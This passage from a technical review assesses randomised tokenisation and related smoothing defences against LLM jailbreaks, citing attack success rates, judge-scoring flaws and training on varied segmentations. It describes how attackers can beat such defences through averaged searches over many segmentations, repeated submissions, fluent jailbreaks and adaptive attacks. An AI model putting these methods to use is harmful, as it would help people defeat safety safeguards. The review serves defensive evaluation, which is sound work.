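The last column shows an attack designed to withstand dropout. Its suffix consists of single characters separated by spaces, which was meant to limit the effect of dropout by leaving the tokeniser almost no merges to skip. On Vicuna the suffix barely worked even without dropout. On Guanaco, dropout cut its success rate from 77% to 50%. One possible reason is that a letter and the space before it can form a single token, which dropout can split. Dropout also changes the tokens of the request itself. With dropout on, the spaced suffix did no better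 than the original one on either model.

Randomising tokenisation also made ordinary answers worse. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, measures how often a judge model prefers a model's reply to one from text-davinci-003. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.41% to 47.64% and Guanaco's from 53.23% to 48.94%.

Two other defences in the same paper worked better against the suffixes. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each request before it reached the model, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the same as for requests without a suffix, but answer quality dropped by 10% to 15%. Perplexity filters caught practically every suffix but also flagged 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average. Re-tokenisation reduced answer quality about as much as paraphrasing, although it was meant to be milder, and let far more attacks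 succeed.

### What counted as a success

All of these success rates come from phrase matching. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases, such as "I cannot", "illegal" and "OpenAI". Souly and colleagues found this kind of scoring unreliable in general, and it is particularly unsuited to testing a defence that can confuse the model.

Scoring errors can favour either the defence or the attack. At a dropout rate of 0.8, Vicuna answered one harmful request by apologising and saying that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. The apology counts as a refusal, so the defence is scored as successful for making the request unreadable. But if a confused model rambles without apologising, its reply is counted as a successful attack. Jain and colleagues checked by hand that the replies were coherent, but a coherent reply can still be harmless.

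In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared re-tokenisation at a dropout rate of 0.2 with several other defences. They scored each reply by checking for refusal phrases and by having GPT-4 rate its harm from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The table shows their results for Vicuna.

| Input | Phrase-based success, no defence | With re-tokenisation | Harm rating, no defence | With re-tokenisation |
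|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (AdvBench) | 8% | 30% | 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Plain requests (HEx-PHI) | 17% | 33% | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| GCG suffix | 100% | 42% | 4.70 | 1.58 |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 4.92 | 2.62 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 88% | 76% | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| DeepInception (fixed fictional scenario) | 100% | 100% | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| SAP30 (prepared attack prompts) | 83% | 72% | 4.18 | 3.80 |
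| Jailbreak templates from the web | 40% | 53% | 3.63 | 2.58 |

By the phrase count, re-tokenisation stopped just over half of the GCG attacks and almost quadrupled the success rate of plain AdvBench requests. It did much better on the harm ratings, where the average with GCG suffixes fell to 1.58, the same as for plain AdvBench requests under the same defence. The suffixes had evidently lost nearly all of their harmful effect, and many of the remaining "successes" must have been harmless.

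The loss of refusals also increased harm much less than the jump from 8% to 30% suggests. The harm rating for plain AdvBench requests rose by 0.24, which is what would happen if 6 replies in 100 went from harmless to extremely harmful. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, re-tokenisation cut GCG's success from 32% to 2%. DeepInception's phrase-based success rose from 10% to 40%, but its harm rating fell slightly, from 1.18 to 1.16, so Llama 2 seems to have stopped using its stock refusals without giving much help.

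Jain and colleagues' success rates for plain requests therefore probably exaggerate how much random splitting weakens refusal. They may also understate how well it disrupts suffixes, since nobody knows how many of the 52% counted as successes on Vicuna were harmful.

### Attacks that don't depend on exact tokens

Re-tokenisation did much less against the rewritten requests and fictional scenarios in Xu and colleagues' test, because these attacks work through their meaning, which stays the same when the text is segmented differently. PAIR's harm rating stayed at 3.76, and DeepInception's at 3.16. SafeDecoding, the paper's own defence, did better than re-tokenisation on every attack in the table. It shifts the probabilities of the first two tokens of the reply towards those of a copy of the model with extra safety training, and it reduced phrase-based success to between 0% and 9%. Xu and colleagues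 were testing their own defence, but that can't explain the gap on PAIR, which succeeded 4% of the time against SafeDecoding and 76% against re-tokenisation. They didn't test how re-tokenisation affects ordinary helpfulness.

Recent reviews mostly leave out re-tokenisation. *SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 20 jailbreak defences but not re-tokenisation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences that screen or alter the input, using 100 jailbreak prompts and open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They didn't test re-tokenisation either, but they did test SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt.

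Pratap and colleagues focused on fluent jailbreaks, which have no fragile suffix for a defence to disrupt. The perplexity filter detected none of them in 3,000 records, and random character changes increased attack success in one of the case studies. Re-tokenisation similarly depends on suffixes being fragile, so it would probably struggle with the same prompts. No one has published a direct comparison on current models, and most of the evidence on refusals comes from 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023.

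### Re-tokenising what a judge reads

Newer evidence comes from using language models to grade other models' answers, as companies and researchers often do. Someone who submits an answer can add text designed to raise its grade. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested eight defences against this on machine translations in six language directions. They counted an attack as successful if the grade rose by more than any real improvement in the translation. Without a defence, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time.

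| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenisation | 16.79% | 29.67% |
| Perplexity filter on sections of text | 21.68% | 40.00% |
| Asking a model to detect attacks | 27.33% | 66.67% |
| Perplexity filter on the whole text | 27.71% | 43.33% |
| Four changes to the judge's prompt | 59.81% to 63.81% | 84.10% to 93.40% |

Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks but also did the most damage. For re-tokenisation and the prompt changes, "benign utility" means how well the judge preserved its normal grades for honest answers. For the filters and the detector, it means the share of honest answers they let through, so the last column isn't strictly comparable between the two groups. Still, a judge that keeps less than 30% of its normal grading behaviour is of little use. Some of the fall in attack success may come from the same damage, since a judge that lowers all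 grades will also lower the attackers' grades.

Li and colleagues average attack success and lost utility into one risk score. Re-tokenisation has the worst score of the eight defences, 43.56%, and asking a model to detect attacks has the best, 30.33%. An undefended judge would score about 30%, slightly better than any of the defences. Equal weighting is questionable for a service that faces few attacks or very damaging ones, but the scores show how much utility is lost in exchange for re-tokenisation's protection.

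Grading translations may be an especially hard case because it depends on small differences in wording, often in a language other than English. Random splitting could hide those differences.

### Longer inputs

Skipping merges nearly always makes the input longer. In the translation experiments of *BPE-Dropout*, a rate of 0.1 made sentences about 1.25 times as long in tokens. At that ratio, a model that can read 100,000 tokens at once can fit only text that normally takes 80,000. The rate of 0.4 that worked best for Jain and colleagues splits text more finely, and in the toy example it nearly triples the length of "lower" on average.

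Xu and colleagues measured a much smaller loss of speed. At a rate of 0.2, the time per token of the reply rose by 3% on Llama 2 and 4% on Vicuna. Dropout lengthens only the input, and their prompts were short compared with the long documents that many services now process. A service that reuses its computation for a fixed system message also could not do so if the message's tokens changed with every request. It can avoid this by applying dropout only to the user's text, which also keeps the control tokens intact.

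A single dropout rate doesn't suit every language. In the *BPE-Dropout* experiments, Chinese and Japanese needed a rate of 0.6 to make sentences 1.25 times as long, while English and French needed only 0.1. A service that used 0.1 for every language would barely change how Chinese text is tokenised. Using 0.6 would often split English words, and "lower" would stay whole only 6% of the time.

### Unequal losses across languages

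Even when text is split equally finely, models lose more performance in some languages than in others. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models on six benchmarks covering 27 languages. They replaced the prompt's usual tokens with either a random segmentation or single characters. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model lost.

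| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These losses don't directly predict those from BPE-dropout, because Ghosh and Jyothi gave every possible segmentation the same chance, whereas dropout at a low rate favours segmentations close to the canonical one. If every segmentation of "lower" were equally likely, the word would stay whole about 14% of the time, compared with 79% at a dropout rate of 0.1.

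Re-tokenisation reduced accuracy least in English, where Qwen's accuracy stayed close to normal even with very fine splits. Accuracy fell much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. In general, the more tokens per word a language usually needs, the more accuracy fell. A company that tested re-tokenisation only in English would therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy for many of its users.

Longer inputs could explain part of this, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one multiple-choice benchmark with segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. They say that the gap largely persists. For Qwen, average accuracy across 24 languages fell from 78.3% to about 75.5%, a relative loss of 3.6%, compared with 8.5% for unrestricted random segmentation. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English. Token boundaries evidently matter apart from input length, but less than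 half of the average loss remained when length was limited. The comparison is imperfect, because a segmentation of nearly the same length may also change fewer tokens.

Qwen's tokeniser already cuts Gujarati, Tamil and several other languages almost into single characters, which leaves little to randomise. A typical Gujarati sentence in the test set has only about 13 segmentations in Qwen's vocabulary, compared with about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have only one. Re-tokenising text in these languages would do users little harm, but it would also hardly change a jailbreak.

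### When random encoding reopens a gap

A service that accepts only text and encodes it canonically is safe from AdvTok, because the model always receives harmful requests in the tokenisation it learned to refuse. Random encoding removes that protection. The attacker still can't choose the segmentation, but the service now produces non-canonical segmentations itself, even when someone types an undisguised harmful request.

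The risk is greatest for a model whose refusal training used only canonical tokenisation. Xu and colleagues' harm ratings suggest that a single random segmentation does limited damage on average. But AdvTok's results show that some segmentations are much worse than average, and an attacker who can resend a request gets a new segmentation each time.

Dropout can also give the model under-trained tokens that the canonical encoder rarely outputs. With Qwen's tokeniser, for instance, a skipped merge in "Infrastructure" could put the glitch token "rastructure" into an ordinary question about roads. None of these experiments measured how often this happens. A provider that replaces glitch tokens, as *GlitchPatch* does, would have to do so after the random encoding.

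The gap should matter less if the service randomises only suspicious prompts. Jain and colleagues recommend combining a detector with defences that alter the input, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a blocked request. If the detector were a perplexity filter, a gibberish suffix would trigger random encoding, while a plain harmful request would keep its canonical tokens and the model's normal refusal. Most harmless users would also avoid the loss of quality. But an attacker who wanted a random segmentation could get one by adding gibberish to the request.

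## Attackers who know that tokenisation is random

The GCG suffixes that lost their effect under BPE-dropout came from a search designed for fixed tokenisation. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, which here means knowing the vocabulary and the dropout rate, but not which merges the tokeniser will skip for a particular message. Such an attacker can look for a suffix that works under many segmentations, choose wording whose effect doesn't depend on token boundaries, or send the same message again.

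### Searching over many segmentations

Where GCG tests a suffix on one token sequence, an adapted search would draw N random segmentations v₁, …, v_N of the request plus the suffix, and look for the suffix that gives an agreeable opening r the highest average probability:

(1/N) × [p(r | v₁) + … + p(r | v_N)]

Suppose a text has four equally likely segmentations. Suffix A gives the opening a probability of 0.9 under the canonical segmentation and 0.001 under each of the others, while suffix B gives it 0.3 under all four. Ordinary GCG selects A, but B has a higher average probability across the four segmentations (0.30 versus 0.23).

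A program might instead average the loss, −log p, because GCG already computes it, but this can lead to a different choice. A suffix with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001 has a higher average probability (0.45) than B but also a higher average loss (3.5 against 1.2), so a search that minimised the loss would choose B.

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, and gives an averaged objective for attacking it. The researchers couldn't optimise this objective with GCG because the altered copies soon had different numbers of tokens. The gradient has one row for each token of the suffix, so GCG could not add the copies' gradients together.

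BPE-dropout would cause the same problem, but only for searches that use gradients, since "lower" alone can become anything from one to five tokens. RAILS, the gradient-free search of Nurlanov and colleagues, encodes each candidate with several models' tokenisers and adds up the losses. An attacker could do the same with several random segmentations from one tokeniser. With 20 segmentations per candidate, GCG's usual 256,000 trial runs would become about 5 million. That is a lot of computation, but the attacker can reuse a suffix once they have it. Jain and colleagues pursued the same goal with less computation by using a suffix of spaced characters, which leaves the tokeniser few merges to skip.

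### Fluent wording and repeated attempts

Re-tokenisation did little against fluent attacks such as PAIR and DeepInception. An attacker who uses such an attack doesn't need to know the dropout rate, or even that the defence exists.

Sending the same message repeatedly takes even less skill. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The Best-of-N character search has to alter the text to vary the model's input, whereas a service with random tokenisation segments the same text differently each time.

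The average success rate for a single try doesn't determine how often repeated tries succeed. If half of an attacker's requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 5%, but 50 tries at each request will succeed on only about half of them. A service could make repetition harder by deriving the random splits from the text itself, so that identical messages are always split the same way, but an attacker could get a new split by making a small change, such as adding a comma.

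### Voting over several copies

SmoothLLM, a defence from Robey and colleagues, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and runs the model on each copy. It then checks which replies are refusals and returns one that agrees with the majority. A service could vote in the same way over random segmentations of the prompt, which would leave its characters unchanged.

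Voting exaggerates whatever most copies do. The table shows the effect with seven copies, where an attack needs at least four successes.

| Chance of success per copy | Chance of winning the vote | At least one win in 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 30% | 13% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 87% | nearly 100% |

Voting works very well against repeated attempts at a weak attack, cutting the 92% chance calculated above to about 1%. It helps much less when the attack has a 30% chance of success on each copy, since the attacker can resubmit the prompt. At 70%, voting makes the first submission more likely to succeed than it would be with a single copy.

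In Robey and colleagues' tests, randomly replacing characters in copies of the prompt stopped most ordinary GCG suffixes from working. With more than six copies, attack success dropped from 98% to under 1% on Vicuna 13B and from about 51% to under 1% on Llama 2 7B. Even with two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, it dropped to 13.9% and 3.1%, respectively.

According to the SmoothLLM paper, defending a prompt takes a few seconds, while GCG needs 90 minutes or more to find a suffix. However, the attacker runs that search once, while the service must generate a reply to each altered copy of every message, including harmless ones. Altering the text also makes the model less accurate. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, using ten copies with 5% of the characters replaced lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 62.1% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 66.1%.

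### What the SmoothLLM certificate assumes

Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. It relies on an assumption they call k-instability: the jailbreak fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and works otherwise. If α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, the vote stops the attack with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

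summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

The result depends heavily on k. Their average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. Changing 5% of the prompt replaces eight characters, usually four or five of them in the suffix. With ten copies, the formula gives the following results.

| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy fails to jailbreak | Vote stops the attack |
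|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% |
| 8 | 0.8% | almost never |

The certificate therefore holds only for fragile attacks, and the attacker decides how fragile the attack is. A suffix optimised over many random changes should have a higher k, which is the purpose of the averaged search.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. To avoid the problem with gradient sizes, they optimised suffixes against a stand-in for SmoothLLM that randomly replaces whole tokens, which keeps the length constant. They then tested those suffixes on SmoothLLM itself, with ten copies. The stand-in alters only the suffix, while SmoothLLM also alters the request, and changing one character can replace several tokens at once. The suffixes were therefore optimised to withstand a different kind of noise, and their failure is weak evidence that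 a search using SmoothLLM's own random changes would fail too.

### Attacks that aren't fragile

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues used fluent jailbreaks to test the assumptions behind SmoothLLM and five other defences. Before examining the results, they wrote down what each defence assumes and what the data should look like if that assumption fails. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt, replacing 10% of the characters in each copy. They predicted that changing a few characters would leave a role-play scenario intact, so the vote across copies would mostly match the undefended model's behaviour.

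| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The averages fit the prediction, but Phi-4's increase was unexpected. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the surface features that Phi-4's refusals depend on without hiding the request. The vote could also contribute, because it pushes any prompt that works on more than half of the copies towards certain success. Chance is another possible explanation, because the increase has a p-value of about 0.03 and the audit makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number.

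Erase-and-Check, another of the six, deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. It assumes that the attack depends on a suffix that can be removed. Attack success was 13.16% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as one would expect if the attack had no such suffix.

The researchers took the wording of most of these prompts from public sources and designed some themselves, but they didn't adapt any to the defences. An attacker who does adapt can do far better. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran their search through SmoothLLM on Llama 3 and succeeded on 99% of requests, compared with 1% to 3% for four older methods. They counted a request as a success if any reply within the budget succeeded.

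### Repairing the text before the vote

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) adds a rewriting step to SmoothLLM. The defence changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then turns the copy back into normal text by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, translating or summarising it. The model answers the rewritten copies, and the service refuses the request if at least half of the answers are refusals. The model should then not have to interpret garbled text, and the original suffix is unlikely to survive both steps.

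The guarantee in the title concerns the vote. If the model refuses each copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

then the defence refuses the request with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, ε is 0.05 and the model must refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact calculation for ten independent copies shows that about 70% would be enough. With fewer than six copies, the formula demands a refusal rate above 100%, so it can't give a 95% guarantee for the cheaper two-copy version that they also test.

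The theorem does not guarantee that the model will refuse the individual copies that often. Lin and colleagues assume that refusals become more likely as the defence disrupts more of the prompt, which is plausible for a gibberish suffix but not for a jailbreak whose meaning survives the rewriting. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts that violate this assumption.

They tested such an attacker with PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request after seeing the target's replies. The table compares prompts that PAIR developed against an undefended model with prompts it developed against each defence. The last column shows how often Vicuna followed harmless instructions exactly.

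| Defence | Vicuna, prepared | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, prepared | GPT-3.5, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – | 56% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-Check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 19.3% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify remains almost as effective under the adaptive attack and, unlike the other two defences, hardly affects ordinary use. But PAIR is a fairly weak attack. AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, used prompts prepared in advance and succeeded against Disrupt-and-Rectify on 38% of requests to Vicuna and 31% of requests to GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues didn't test an adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo.

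### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks can defeat defences that had seemed effective. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Four kinds of attack repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and improve the prompt. One uses gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better prompts, and a third is an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the changes. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

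| Approach | Defence | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
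| | MELON | 95% |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. In a selected subset, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

The twelve defences don't include SmoothLLM or any defence that randomises tokenisation, so any conclusion about random tokenisation is by analogy. MELON offers a partial parallel because it also depends on something the attacker doesn't know. It runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The search defeated it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. But an attacker can learn MELON's fixed procedure, whereas BPE-dropout makes new random choices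 for every message.

The choice of attack methods is a better reason for doubt. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching in text. A text search needs only replies or scores, so variable token lengths don't stop it. Random tokenisation would make the scores noisier, so the attacker would need more queries to tell a good prompt from a lucky one. Many of the successful prompts were also fluent instructions, which random splitting disrupts least.

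### When confusion counts as success

Phrase matching distorted the SmoothLLM results too. Robey and colleagues noticed that changing 20% of the characters sometimes led to a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer, when SmoothLLM used four or fewer copies. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and the phrase check counted this as a jailbreak. SmoothLLM's vote used the same check, so confused replies could also outvote refusals.

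Repeated attempts make this worse, because each reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of passing at least one of a hundred such replies.

In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and generated 100 replies to each at an ordinary randomness setting. With a single reply per request, none of their three automated judges had found a success. The table shows the share of requests with at least one success in 100 replies.

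| How they judged success | Success within 100 replies |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model using the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

Some replies that passed the phrase check were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The model judge agreed well with the human reader. However, the reader had no fixed criteria, and the researchers present the 42% as an informal estimate.

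Llama 2 apparently gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests without any attack, such as a suffix or a changed segmentation, because its replies vary. So if a test allowed 100 tries against a model with BPE-dropout and reported 50% success, the dropout might have had no effect.

### What a fair test would include

A fair test of randomised tokenisation would give the attacker the model, the vocabulary and the dropout rate, and hide only the random choices. The attacks would include a text search that scores each suffix on several segmentations, a model that rewrites the request based on the defended model's replies, and attempts by human attackers. The final success rate should be measured on new segmentations, because a suffix may work only on the ones used in the search.

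Evaluators should also run each attack against the same model with canonical tokens and the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this comparison and a curve showing how success grows with the number of attempts. Both runs should include plain requests, since random splitting can weaken refusals. Pratap and colleagues advise reporting cases where a defence makes a model less safe.

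The judge should count only replies that give real help with the harmful request, and people should check a sample of its verdicts, including those on confused replies. Nasr and colleagues manually verified their successful attacks because automated judges are models that a prompt can fool. The researchers should also test a voting version, report how much extra computation it needs, and measure accuracy on harmless questions in several languages.

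A test has to try each prompt enough times to detect a small chance of success. If a prompt fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 3% per try at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed 78% of the time.

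## Training models on varied segmentations

Random tokenisation can weaken refusals as well as attacks because it gives a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A developer could reduce this mismatch by training the model on many segmentations of each text until it responds to all of them similarly. The service could still encode messages canonically, so users would notice no difference.

Even in a trained model, a word's embedding can differ greatly from those of its pieces. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.21 between "assignment" and its parts "assign" and "ment" (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The rest of the model has to learn the connection, and can learn it only indirectly from text split in the canonical way.

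Training on varied segmentations directly teaches a model to answer correctly however a question is segmented. Normally the developer adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log p(a | v), where a is the right answer and v is the canonical segmentation of the question. In varied training, v is a new random segmentation each time, so the developer reduces the average loss over many segmentations. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when a word in the question is segmented canonically as "lower", and 0.1 when it is segmented as "low, er". The canonical loss is 0.1, which leaves little to correct. The average loss over both segmentations is 1.2, nearly all of it from the second, so training concentrates on the segmentation that the model handles badly.

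### Splitting tokens at random

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to vary segmentations. The program first encodes the text canonically. At each step, it then picks a token at random and replaces it with a random pair of vocabulary entries that spell the same string, or skips the step if no such pair exists. A text of n tokens gets p × n steps. With the usual p of 0.1, a 100-token text gets ten steps and grows to at most 110 tokens.

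In the toy vocabulary, "lower" can only split into "low" and "er". A second step splits either "low" into "lo" and "w" or "er" into "e" and "r". The program needs only the vocabulary, whereas BPE-dropout needs the list of merges and has to re-encode the text from the start.

Sims and colleagues also argue that BPE-dropout is hard to use on existing models, because it can output intermediate tokens that the vocabulary no longer contains. This problem affects only tokenisers that remove intermediate tokens. Many keep them, and other researchers have trained existing Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with BPE-dropout.

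StochasTok's purpose was to teach models about letters, but some of the tests also show more consistent behaviour across segmentations. Sims and colleagues gave two small models six segmentations of "The chef sighed and put the". The model with ordinary training continued each one differently. The model trained with StochasTok wrote "dish on the table" after five of them. After the sixth it began "moustache", in three non-canonical tokens, so it had also learned to write in fragments.

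In another test, small models learned to add numbers. The StochasTok model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when the questions were tokenised with three methods absent from its training. A model trained on single characters got almost every answer wrong when digits were grouped into larger tokens. Varied tokenisation during training evidently mattered more than small tokens.

### The segmentations that StochasTok misses

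In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on varied segmentations also protects a model from an attacker who chooses the segmentation. They first found two faults in StochasTok's sampling.

StochasTok is biased towards some segmentations. Suppose a first split leaves two pieces, one of which can be split further in only one way and the other in four. StochasTok picks each piece half the time, so the first piece's only split has probability 1/2 and each of the second piece's four splits has probability 1/8. The order of the splits adds a further bias. Three steps on "lower" produce "lo, w, e, r" twice as often as "l, o, w, er", because two orders of splitting lead to the first and only one leads to the second.

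The other fault is that StochasTok can never produce some segmentations. In their example, "revolution" is a single token, and the vocabulary also contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", so no sequence of two-way splits leads to "re, vol, ution". StochasTok also never moves a boundary between canonical tokens. It could split "p, enguin" further but could not produce "peng, uin", which an attacker using AdvTok could choose.

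Steger and colleagues propose two alternatives:

- StochasTok-uni first draws the number of splits for each canonical token, with the same probabilities as StochasTok. It then picks uniformly among all the ways to cut that token into that many pieces. This includes "re, vol, ution" but still preserves the canonical boundaries.
- Uniform-k picks uniformly among all segmentations of the whole text at distance k from the canonical one, using the graph method from *Adversarial Tokenization*. It can therefore also produce "peng, uin".

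### Results at each stage of training

The main test was a set of letter-level questions called Language Game, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. For the attack, they adapted AdvTok's greedy search to look for the segmentation v that maximises

max p(wrong answer | v) − p(right answer | v)

where the maximum is over the wrong options. A positive value means that the model answers wrongly.

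They also used CUTE, a set of tasks such as spelling a word or deleting a letter from it. The table gives the CUTE accuracy of a 50-million-parameter model they trained from scratch. "Varied" pre-training means StochasTok with one split for every two tokens, and "varied" fine-tuning means uniform-k at its highest setting. The last two columns differ in where the attacker's search began.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Canonical input | Attack, canonical start | Attack, random start |
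|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62% | 7% | 2% |
| Varied | Canonical | 79% | 21% | 9% |
| Canonical | Varied | 74% | 43% | 38% |
| Varied | Varied | 86% | 71% | 67% |

Pre-training on varied segmentations made the model much better at the tasks but only slightly harder to attack. Fine-tuning on them improved robustness far more, and combining the two worked best. A skill the model learned late from canonical tokens stayed easy to break, even after varied pre-training.

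Fine-tuning also worked on a larger existing model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which Steger and colleagues call Llama-1b. They trained only a small set of added weights, using ten random segmentations of each of 10,000 Language Game questions. The next table shows how accuracy changed when the test questions switched from canonical tokens to a segmentation drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

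| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Canonical input | Change with random segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| Uniform-k | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-k | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

The broader schemes helped more at the lower setting. With one split for every two tokens, even StochasTok removed nearly all the loss. Uniform-k kept accuracy on canonical input between 93.8% and 96.2%, and most of that variation could be chance because the test had 500 questions.

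The attack did much more damage than random segmentation. It cut the accuracy of the model with canonical fine-tuning from 94% to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With uniform-k fine-tuning, the attack reduced accuracy only to 69.6%, a loss of about a quarter.

A follow-up test by Steger and colleagues suggests that robustness depends mainly on coverage, the range of segmentations a scheme can produce, although they emphasise uniform sampling. When they gave StochasTok three-way splits, it could reach more segmentations and robustness improved, even though the sampling was still biased. When they made the sampling uniform but allowed only the segmentations that StochasTok could already reach, robustness didn't improve significantly. These differences appeared only when the attacker started from a random segmentation or could change more tokens at each step.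 Against the easiest version of the attack, all the varied schemes did equally well.

BPE-dropout also made Llama-1b and a small Qwen model more robust than canonical fine-tuning did. StochasTok-uni and uniform-k did about as well or better at what seemed to be similar strengths, but those strengths are hard to match because a single dropout rate can produce very different numbers of splits. Steger and colleagues encoded one 15-word sentence 50,000 times at each of several rates:

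| Dropout rate | Average number of splits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 to 6 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 0 to 14 |
| 0.50 | 22.4 | 6 to 44 |
| 0.75 | 53.1 | 29 to 78 |

Finally, they put solved examples in non-canonical tokens into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. This did little on ordinary benchmarks. With ten examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 71.3% of randomly segmented school science questions correctly when the examples were canonical, and between 71.5% and 75.2% when they were varied. The effect was larger on Language Game under attack, where five varied examples raised accuracy from 18.8% to about 50%. Steger and colleagues call this mild, perhaps because fine-tuning achieved more. Varied examples can also lower accuracy, as fully random ones did on canonical commonsense questions, from 68.3% to 62.3%.

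### What the theoretical bound covers

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a change of segmentation can alter a model's output. For a model with one layer, if at most k tokens change, the output moves by no more than

γ = √2 × ‖W‖ × (d/(d − 1))² × C₁ × C₂ × √k

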